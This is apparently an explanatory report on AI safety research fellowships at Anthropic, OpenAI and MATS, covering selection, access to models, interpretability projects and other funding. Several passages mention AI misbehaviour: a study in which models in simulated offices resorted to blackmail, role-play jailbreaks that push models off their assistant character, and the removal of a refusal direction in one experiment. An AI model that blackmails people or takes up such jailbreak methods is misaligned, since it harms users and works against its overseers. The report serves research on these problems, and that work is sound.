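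OpenAI says more explicitly that its fellows receive "API credits and other resources as appropriate" and have no internal system access. Internal system access could include access to the company's code, research tools and unreleased models as well as to a model's internals. On a narrow reading, the restriction wouldn't stop OpenAI from building a service that returned activations to outsiders, but OpenAI offers fellows no such service.

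MATS's announcements list money, housing, mentors and offices, but not access to closed models. MATS is an educational and research nonprofit and doesn't develop models, so a fellow would have to get such access through a mentor's employer, on that employer's conditions. Having a mentor from Google DeepMind or Anthropic doesn't in itself entitle a fellow to use the company's internal models.

Anthropic's programme page for the January cohort describes several past projects that might have been exceptions in practice. In one, fellows developed and open-sourced a method for producing attribution graphs. The released tools work on a set of models that outside researchers can also study, and Anthropic doesn't say that the fellows traced Claude.

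In a second project, a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made the work a key part of the safeguards on its models, but this doesn't establish that the fellow had internal access, because the fellow could have developed the method on other models.

In a third project, fellows put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices and observed when the models resorted to blackmail or other harm. The models could send emails and read sensitive information. Such an experiment can be done through ordinary APIs, and the fellows presumably used the models of Anthropic's competitors as ordinary outside users.

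Anthropic doesn't describe any of these fellows as having used a non-public model or read Claude's activations. In principle, a mentor employed by Anthropic could run a fellow's code on an internal model and share the results, but the published terms neither offer nor forbid this. An applicant whose idea depends on it may want to ask during the research discussion in Anthropic's interview process.

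### How do the programmes choose?

*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis, gives detailed figures for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. It appears to be MATS's own work because it relies on application records that outsiders would be unlikely to have, though it isn't on MATS's main website. Most interpretability applicants would choose the empirical track, which covers experimental work on models.

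| Stage, summer 2026 | All applicants | Chose the empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 |

MATS made offers to 5.7% of all applicants and to 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 107 empirical-track applicants who received offers may have received them from streams in other tracks. A companion analysis, *Stream–applicant matching*, reports that 108 people accepted. It also counts 1,059 applicants at the mentors' review instead of 804, so the figures for the middle stages are less reliable than those for offers.

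Competition has increased. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same series, reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three.

Between the first screen and the mentors' review, MATS cut the field by about 60%, using scores that a language model assigned to each application. For the empirical track, it combined them as follows:

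$$S = 0.50\,rR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,P, \qquad T = 0.50\,M + 0.30\,W + 0.20\,Q$$

$R$ is the score for research skills, $T$ for technical execution and $P$ for soft skills. Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering ($M$), software engineering ($W$) and mathematics ($Q$). The factor $r$ measures how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams. It is 1 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one.

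MATS welcomes people without machine learning experience, but this formula puts them at a disadvantage. An applicant from a distant field with otherwise perfect scores would get 0.80, while one with a direct match would get 1. Mathematics contributes only 7% of the total (0.35 × 0.20), yet according to the overview of the selection analysis, interpretability streams weight mathematics and research skills heavily in their own rankings. A strong mathematician with little engineering experience could therefore be screened out before reaching the mentors most likely to want them. The overview acknowledges that the single score is a compromise between kinds of research and recommends giving reviewers a separate score for each.

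The same overview suggests that selection is fairly noisy. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no correlation with those ratings. This is partly because mentors rate only admitted fellows, who were selected for high scores, so their scores vary less than those of the full pool. Even so, a rejection is weak evidence about somebody's ability to do the research.

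References also mattered, and one from an AI safety organisation predicted selection more strongly than any other type. That favours applicants who already have contacts in the field. The figures may describe one well-known route poorly, because the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda selects his fellows through a process parallel to MATS's and the overview leaves him out of its comparisons between streams.

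Anthropic and OpenAI don't give applicant numbers in their announcements, so outsiders can't calculate their acceptance rates. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in its first cohort and has had more than 200 since early 2025. Its selection process starts with an application and a reference check, continues with technical assessments and interviews, and ends with a research discussion. According to Scholars World, OpenAI's process is similar and ends with a live interview with possible mentors. Both companies say applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning.

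Applicants also have to wait. OpenAI closed applications on 3 May for a programme starting in mid-September, and told applicants to expect a decision by 25 July. For winter 2027, MATS set a deadline of 6 September and planned to send offers in November for a start on 19 January. Someone living on savings would need other income for four months or more before the first payment, and for much of that time wouldn't know whether they had been accepted.

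### Whom do the work rules exclude?

Anthropic has the most restrictive rules. Fellows must have permission to work full-time in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and must stay in that country during the programme, so they can't work remotely from elsewhere. Anthropic says it can't currently sponsor visas for fellows. When the programme launched, Anthropic asked that fellows have permission to work in the United States or the United Kingdom but said it might accept fellows elsewhere case by case. It has since added Canada, and its 2026 listing no longer mentions case-by-case exceptions.

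OpenAI appears to be more flexible. Scholars World reports that OpenAI can support fellows on J-1 exchange visitor visas and, if their university approves, foreign students already in the United States on F-1 visas. OpenAI says fellows may work remotely, but doesn't specify in its announcement from which countries.

MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows come from outside the United States. It supports J-1 visas for Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. It says that fellows who have trouble getting an American visa can probably take part from the London office instead, but they would have to arrange their own right to be there. MATS also considers remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. The Residency offers visa support as needed and up to $25,000 towards relocation.

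All three programmes expect 40 hours a week, which is difficult for anyone with a job, a teaching load or small children. For exceptionally strong candidates, MATS can reduce this to 20 hours, with a proportionally smaller stipend. Fellows who come to the United States on a J-1 visa can't use this option, although they could work part-time remotely or from Britain.

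## What have fellows in interpretability produced?

Fellows at Anthropic and MATS have produced software, trained feature dictionaries and papers. Outside researchers have adopted circuit-tracer in particular, a free library that builds attribution graphs. Anthropic's researchers had already traced such graphs in Claude, but two fellows were the first to publish code for it, in May 2025.

### The circuit-tracing library

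The fellows were Michael Hanna, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two of the Anthropic researchers behind the original method, mentored them. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the group Decode Research built the library into Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore a model's features without writing code.

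Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain how it works. The user supplies a model and a transcoder for each of its MLP blocks. The library runs the model on a prompt, records which features are active, and freezes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they took in that run. With those values fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, from features in earlier layers and from the transcoders' errors. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ in a form equivalent to

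$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, \bigl(e_t^\top J \, d_s\bigr)$$

Here $a_s$ is how strongly the source is active, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to, and $e_t$ is the direction the later feature reads from. $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a signal from the source to the later feature. If the bracket equals 0.2 and $a_s$ is 3, the source adds 0.6 to the later feature's input.

One backward pass from a feature computes how much each earlier node contributes to it. The library repeats this for up to ten likely next tokens and for the features that contribute to them, then removes weak nodes and links so that a person can read the rest. Error nodes represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders do not reproduce.

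Hanna and colleagues tried the library on a result Anthropic had found in its own models. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B answered "Austin", and the graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original strength. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. Because the multipliers are large, though, it is weaker evidence of how much these features affect the answer in an ordinary run.

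Because attention is frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms. Each graph describes a single prompt, and people still do most of the labelling and grouping by hand.

The first release came with examples for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. By November 2025 the library could handle models with 14 billion weights, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that version 0.3.1 added Gemma 3 and opened the library to any model in Hugging Face's Transformers collection, after some setup. The user still needs transcoders for the chosen model. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page for version 0.5.0, which somebody uploaded from a copy of the main project, lists these ready-made sets:

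| Model | Weights | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Single-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Single-layer |

The fellowship's compute budget probably mattered most for training transcoders, which Hanna and colleagues describe as computationally intensive. They trained one cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, two for Gemma 2 2B, and sets of single-layer transcoders for Llama and five sizes of Qwen3. Using the trained transcoders takes far less compute. The library loads their decoders from disk only when needed, so tracing Gemma 2 2B takes about 15 GB of GPU memory, which Google Colab offers for free. Larger models take up to 40 GB.

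The fellows didn't need access to Claude's internals to write the library, but access would have let them compare its graphs with Anthropic's on the same prompts. Their mentors knew the method firsthand, so an outsider working from the published description would probably have needed longer.

Other groups have since built on the circuit-tracer library. *CLT-Forge* uses it to compute graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adapts the fellows' single-layer version to a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to group a graph's features automatically, which would reduce manual work, and calls circuit-tracer the open-source reference implementation. Neuronpedia (2026) announced in April that the library now supports transcoders from researchers at Meta, and listed a community project that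 looks for recurring patterns in the graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses attribution graphs to look for signs of faulty reasoning steps, though it may not use circuit-tracer to produce them. More of these projects improve the tools than use them to learn something new about a model.

### Does a model plan ahead?

Hanna used the library himself in another fellowship project. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) examine whether a model chooses a word before it writes the words leading up to it. They call this planning only if a representation of the later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. A successful probe for the later word would not show that either condition holds, since the model may not use the information the probe finds.

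Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. Only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for the article. Setting the noun features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases that models had gotten wrong, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features didn't help. The middle-sized models therefore seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

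The models planned much less in verse. Given 985 opening lines, the largest model produced a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened features for a different one. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence the ending. But the words before the ending fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the second condition was not met.

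In an earlier Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan further ahead than the model Hanna and Ameisen studied. A feature for "rabbit" shaped the whole line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", including the words before the rhyme. Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable, but the two models were also trained differently and studied with different feature dictionaries. With access to Haiku's internals, Hanna and Ameisen could have run the same couplets and interventions on both models to narrow down the explanation.

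Hanna and Ameisen's experiments take about one day on a single H200 and 3 TB of disk space, which almost any research budget would cover. They were limited more by the supply of transcoders. The Qwen3 sets stop at the 14-billion-parameter model, so they could test the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter model but couldn't trace the circuits behind it. They call their work the largest feature-circuit study of open models to date, and say that larger studies are scarce because large models lack open transcoders. Another fellow with a bigger compute budget could train those transcoders without any company's permission.

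### Traits and characters

Chen and colleagues wrote a paper in the Anthropic programme in 2025 on steering a model's personality with persona vectors. The method starts from an ordinary description of a trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An automated procedure then collects replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and the difference between the two groups' average activations is the persona vector. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses it. Developers can also track a model's position along the vector to detect unwanted changes in character, such as after fine-tuning. Other researchers have since made ten such vectors, two for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them to adjust several traits together.

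The method needs little compute, but an outsider who wanted to apply it to Claude would need access to Claude's activations.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extend the idea from single traits to whole characters. They wanted to know where a chatbot's usual helpful assistant character sits among all the characters it could play, and why the chatbot sometimes drops that character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle, and averaged each model's activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's default behaviour minus the average across the roles it fully adopted.

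The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when simulated users asked for help with coding or writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about their own nature. The further a model had drifted, the more often it complied with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

To hold the model in place, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for its position along the axis $v$:

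$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula raises the position $\langle h, v\rangle$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested it on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability.

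However, the jailbreaks originally worked between 65% and 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to just over a third of them working. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the best layers and threshold using the same tests whose results they report, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is. Other language models simulated most of the users, although people checked that the conversations looked natural.

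This project used more computing power than the planning study. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 replies for each role, or 330,000 per model, before they steered anything, and they used another language model to grade the replies. A fellowship can pay for the processors and API calls, which a doctoral student with no cloud budget would struggle to afford.

With access to Claude's internals, the five researchers could have checked whether a commercial assistant has a similar axis and whether Anthropic's character training keeps Claude closer to one end of it. Three of them work at Anthropic, so the company could run these tests itself, but the published experiments cover only the three open-weight models.

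### Can a model notice a change to its activations?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Anthropic fellows investigated how language models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Anthropic's in-house researchers had first reported this ability in Claude. They added a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes answered yes and named the concept.

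The fellows tested 500 concepts. With the standard prompt, Gemma detected some of the concepts they added and never reported one when they hadn't added any. Two groups of features seem to produce this behaviour. "Gate" features in later layers push the model towards answering "No" by default, and features in earlier layers respond to the added concept and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a shared set of gates.

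The fellows also found that Gemma could detect far more added concepts than it normally reported. At a lower injection strength, it detected 10.8% of them. When the fellows removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Even then, the model correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of cases.

The fellows used the public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find when the ability appears. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version both gave many false alarms. False alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, while some real detections remained. To check this, the fellows themselves trained the fine-tuned version on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its detection rate was then 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they instead trained it only to imitate the preferred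 answers, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false-alarm rate.

Adding a concept disturbs the model artificially, and the researchers tell the model in the standard prompt that they may do this. Without that explanation, Gemma detected fewer concepts and gave more false alarms. The experiments therefore don't establish that a model can report on its own states in normal use.

They also don't show that Claude uses the same features. To find out, the fellows would have needed to trace the circuit in Claude, where the effect first appeared. They would probably also have needed a good deal of engineering support, since the in-house study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), credits two colleagues with supporting the infrastructure for collecting activations. With access to only the finished Claude, they couldn't have found out which stage of training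 produces the ability, because that takes checkpoints. For that question, the open model was more useful to the fellows than remote access to Claude's activations would have been.

The fellows used more compute than many university budgets could cover. Besides Gemma and OLMo, they tested Qwen3-235B, whose weights take up 470 GB at 16 bits. Running it at that precision takes a machine with eight H100s, which rents for about $32 an hour on demand.

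### What do the programmes count?

In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers and over 40% received a full-time offer. The second figure counts offers, though people sometimes repeat it as the share Anthropic hired. The listing doesn't give the number of fellows who accepted. Both figures cover the whole programme, of which interpretability is one part.

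A high publication rate isn't surprising, because Anthropic selects people who can do research, gives them a mentor and a budget, and sets a public output as the goal. The 80% figure still shows that fellows usually finish something, even though the programme lasts only a few months. It doesn't measure the quality of the papers or how many would exist without the programme.

MATS reports combined totals for all its cohorts. When it opened applications for summer 2026, it counted 446 fellows over four years and more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. About 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded an organisation. In a longer post in January, MATS (2026) reported over 500 researchers and more than 160 papers. The higher count of researchers may include people the first count left out.

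On either count, MATS has produced about one paper for every three people. This ratio can't show whether MATS is less productive than Anthropic's programme, because a paper written by three fellows counts as three successful fellows in Anthropic's measure but as one paper in MATS's. A few prolific alumni could also account for many of the MATS papers. About 75% of MATS fellows continue into the extension, so many of the papers probably took much more than 12 weeks of funding.

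Adding up the outputs of MATS and the Anthropic programme would overstate what they produced, because both can count the same paper. Lu lists both as affiliations on *The Assistant Axis*, so each could fairly count it.

The career figures need care for a different reason. In its listing, Anthropic seeks people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so the share of fellows who get offers partly measures how well the programme recruits staff. A fellow who takes the job may gain access to Claude's internals and do better research as a result, but is no longer an independent researcher. MATS's 80% also includes people at AI companies. Its announcements don't separate them from those at universities and nonprofits, so the figure doesn't show how many independent researchers the programme has added.

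### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

Hanna's record shows why it is hard to tell what fellows would have produced without Anthropic's support. While working on the planning paper, he also had a Google PhD Fellowship and an OpenAI grant. In a research statement, he describes his earlier methods for finding circuits and another of his libraries, which supports part of a public benchmark for interpretability methods. He would very likely have published on circuits without Anthropic.

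Without the fellowship, someone else would probably have released an open-source version of the tracing method. Hanna and colleagues mention a second open-source implementation, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, that appeared around the same time. The *CLT-Forge* team built their training library with money from the German and Canadian governments, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the fellows' library came with trained transcoders and a public website, and outsiders used both. The fellowship may have made the tool available sooner and in a more usable form, which is a real benefit but smaller than the full value of the tool.

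MATS, however, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as saying it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn is well placed to judge how his own organisation began. But he is a MATS alumnus and mentor, and MATS chose the quotation for an advertisement, so it is weak evidence about the typical fellow.

A programme's effect is the difference between what its fellows did and what they would have done without it. If 80 of every 100 fellows end up working in AI safety and 60 of them would have done so anyway, the programme changed 20 careers. If only 30 would have, it changed 50. People who apply to MATS already want to work in the field, so the number who would have got there anyway is unlikely to be small. Anthropic and MATS publish their success rates without a matching figure for rejected applicants, so readers can't tell from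 those rates how many careers the programmes changed.

MATS has most of what it would need to compare applicants it accepted with those it nearly accepted. In its summer 2026 selection, 189 applicants were ranked by at least one research stream, and 126 of them received offers. The other 63 may not differ much in ability, since application data only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings in earlier cohorts. MATS could ask both groups after two years what they had published and where they worked.

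One cohort would be enough to detect a large effect. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of the others were working in AI safety, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 14 points. A 10-point gap would be too small to distinguish from chance, but three cohorts of the same size would be enough to detect it. The comparison would still be flawed, because the mentors preferred the applicants who got offers, which would make the programme look better than it is. Some of the 63 would also have joined other fellowships, which would make it look worse.

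OpenAI's first cohort runs until February 2027, so it has no completed projects yet. OpenAI should already know which finalists it turned down, which would let it track them and the fellows from the start.

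## What can a researcher without a fellowship obtain?

A researcher without a fellowship can apply to the model companies for API credits, to grantmakers for cash, and to public bodies for computing time. University researchers may also qualify for free subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers can use cash and computing time to study a model's internals, but credits and subscriptions help only with other parts of a project.

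### API credits

Anthropic gives free API credits for AI safety research through its External Researcher Access Program. Successful applicants normally get $1,000, and in rare cases more, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands a month and doesn't reply to those it rejects, so applicants who hear nothing after the review can assume they were rejected.

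The credits work only with Anthropic's standard models, and the programme doesn't include fine-tuning. The company keeps its non-public models for a very small number of partners who test them before release. Researchers who want to repeat an older experiment can use a separate form to request certain retired models, which cost the normal price.

Anthropic's usage policy also applies to credit holders, which can hinder safety research. For example, a researcher might repeat the jailbreak experiments of Lu and colleagues on an open-weight model and send the harmful replies to Claude for grading. If enough of those prompts break the policy, Anthropic will act against the account. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. For jailbreaking research, Anthropic also runs a bug bounty that pays people who find ways past its safeguards.

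OpenAI runs a similar Researcher Access Program, which offers up to $1,000 in credits for any of its public models. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the programme to people actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, and to nonprofits that do research. An unaffiliated researcher therefore doesn't qualify. Anthropic lists no such requirement on its help page.

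OpenAI's credits arrive four to six weeks after each review, so someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months. The credits expire after a year, and a researcher who moves to another university can't take them along. Both companies also restrict their programmes to countries where they offer their APIs.

### What $1,000 buys

APIs charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

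$$\text{cost} = \frac{T_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

$T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are their prices per million tokens. Ignoring input, $1,000 buys 50 million output tokens at $20 per million. Input usually costs less per token. The examples below assume $4 per million input tokens, but prices vary a lot between models.

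A judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50 would cost half a cent per call, so $1,000 would pay for 200,000 calls. The 50,000 calls to Claude in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* would cost $250 at that length. If the judge wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, $1,000 would pay for about 23,000 calls.

Labelling features is also affordable. If a model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature and writes a 100-token description, each label costs one cent. A researcher could label all 16,000 features of a typical small dictionary for $160.

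The API credits don't let a researcher study the model that does the labelling, because the API returns only its output. OpenAI lists interpretability among the programme's areas of interest, with the question "How do these models work, mechanistically?" An applicant can pursue that question on an open-weight model and use the credits for grading and labelling, but can't study the internals of OpenAI's own models.

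A researcher can't spend API credits on rented GPUs. $1,000 in cash would buy about 250 H100-hours at $3.99 each, enough to repeat the *CLT-Forge* training run for Llama-3.2-1B with more than 100 hours left over. For interpretability, $1,000 in credits is therefore worth less than $1,000 in cash, unless the project would have spent that much on API calls anyway.

### Free subscriptions for academics

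In July 2026, OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for academics in science, mathematics and engineering. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI planned to start with 10,000 researchers that summer and reach 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must belong to a selected degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity and describe their research and how they intend to use ChatGPT.

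Each successful applicant can invite four collaborators from the same institution, who count towards the total of 100,000 accounts. If every successful applicant invited four, the accounts would go to 20,000 research groups.

The Axios article *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* compares the offer to a year of ChatGPT Pro, which would cost $2,400 at $200 a month. It also notes that the programme doesn't meet a central request from people who study AI itself, which is access to model weights and training data. OpenAI designed the offer for researchers who use AI in their work. An interpretability researcher can still use the included coding tool, Codex, to write and debug experiments on an open-weight model.

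Anthropic followed in August with 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists standard seats as free for 12 months and premium seats at $15 a month. A principal investigator (the head of a research group) has to apply, and can then invite the group. The University of Maryland's guide, *Claude Team for Scientists*, lists a limit of 25 seats per group and includes computer science labs as eligible. A doctoral student can get a seat this way only if their supervisor signs up, and a researcher with no group can't get one.

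### Grants

A cash grant can pay for rent and food as well as GPUs, unlike credits and subscriptions. Several funders give grants to individuals, but the options changed a lot in 2025 and 2026, so older lists are unreliable.

Until 2026, researchers with small projects often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported work on reducing risks from AI and other long-term dangers. The fund has closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, according to Lundin (2026) in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000, which is a useful guide to what one person might have received.

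EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* is always open and accepts applications from individuals, including for technical research. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000. A $60,000 grant could cover six months at the $7,680 a month that MATS pays in its extension phase and leave almost $14,000 for compute, or about 3,500 H100-hours. That is more than three times the compute that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used in total.

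However, the new fund started with only about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants at the old fund's average grant size. Lundin, who runs the fund, hopes to raise much more and warns that replies will be slow in the first few months.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), by one of the departing managers, lists grants to individuals among those that created legal complexity for the charity that hosts the fund. The new fund still makes grants to individuals, and its staff are working on better procedures for handling them.

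About $2.8 million of the old fund's money is going to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform shared by several donors. Applicants can reach several of these donors, including some anonymous ones, with one form. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $40,000 project, a donor with $6 million to give would pay $30,000 and one with $2 million would pay $10,000.

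Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, used to offer funding closer to what many interpretability researchers need. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited work on probes for monitoring activations, alternatives to sparse autoencoders for finding features, and benchmarks for interpretability methods. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants could request money solely for cloud computing or API use. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, although the form stayed open until July for revised proposals and some late ones.

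Coefficient Giving still accepts applications, including from individuals, for capacity building, which means helping other people work on AI risks through training, events or online infrastructure, for example. Someone who wants to teach a course in interpretability would fit the programme well, and someone who wants to maintain a library like circuit-tracer could make a reasonable case. A researcher who only wants to run experiments probably wouldn't fit.

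The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project supports research on preventing AI systems from taking harmful actions and on designing systems that don't attempt them. An interpretability proposal would have to serve one of those aims. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for the first round lists "independent researcher" as a type of applicant, alongside academic teams and start-ups. Grantees can receive cash, cloud computing credits and help from AISI's experts.

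Grantees can use cloud credits to rent processors for studying model internals. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helped fund the project, reported that Amazon would provide up to £5 million in credits. If AISI had divided the full amount evenly among the 60 projects it chose, each would have received about £83,000, enough for roughly 16,000 H100-hours at Amazon's on-demand price.

AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%, which is close to the rate for MATS. AISI's *How to apply* lists a six-week application window, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, so anyone interested in a later round would benefit from having a proposal ready before it opens. In March 2026, according to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, applications were closed and AISI expected to reopen them that summer.

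Two other calls had deadlines in 2026. One came from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that helped pay for *CLT-Forge*, and its deadline was 17 May, according to a listing titled *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The other is a $1 million round on Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* for projects that reduce existential risks from AI (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). It has a priority deadline in July, accepts late applications while money remains, and doesn't require applicants to have a legal entity.

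All the programmes below accept individuals, but they differ widely in size and timing:

| Programme | Sum | When to apply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Any time | EA Funds |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million across the first round | Any time; rounds about every three months | *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* |
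| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | After 13 July 2026, only while money remains | Manifund |
| Capacity building, Coefficient Giving | About $300,000 on average, with smaller grants to individuals | Open until further notice | Coefficient Giving |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 | Reopening expected in summer 2026 | AISI |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $5 million or more | Closed 17 May 2026 | *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* |

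The Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit, also accepts applications from individuals. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives a deadline of 31 October 2026 and an expected review time of about three months. Applicants can also agree to let the institute share their proposals with Lightcone Commons.

FAR.AI gives grants to academics and independent researchers, but only if an expert with a strong track record nominates them. Its *Grantmaking* page attributes this rule to a shortage of people to evaluate applications. Requiring nominations favours researchers who already know people in the field, as references do in MATS's selection.

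### Public computing

Governments also give researchers computing time. In the United States, the main programme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) lists it among the access programmes that were taking applications, or had announced a future round, on 19 September 2026.

Researchers with a GPU allocation can load an open-weight model and work on its internals. But every programme on Lavinda's list names academic or nonprofit researchers as eligible or as its target group, so someone with no affiliation may not qualify for NAIRR. NAIRR's public terms also don't specify how long an allocation lasts, which makes a long training run harder to plan.

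Britain has a comparable public programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The deadline for one route, a cloud pilot at the Hartree Centre, had passed by the time Lavinda checked. The Alignment Project, also publicly backed in Britain, offers cloud credits for alignment work.

Some universities and regional groups run their own credit schemes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI awards Google Cloud credits, and a consortium in Connecticut offers computing credits. Lavinda left out the general research credits from Google and Amazon because their pages didn't explicitly mention AI. These general credits may be more useful for interpretability than API credits, because cloud credits can generally pay for a GPU. Researchers who only need to run experiments on a large open-weight model can also try a shared service that hosts such models, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric.

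### From an award to actual use

A researcher who wins credits or seats can't always start using them, because a university may have to approve the tool first. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, calls this the authorization gap.

Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programmes and kept the 10 that met criteria set in advance. Six of the 10 came from OpenAI or Anthropic, including both credit programmes and both subscription offers. Lavinda wrote a codebook of ten questions, such as who can apply, how long access lasts and who is responsible for misuse. After a trial on three programmes and one revision, the codebook was applied in two separate passes with the help of an AI model, each without access to the other's answers.

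| Finding | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States who can apply | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Restricts the type of institution | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
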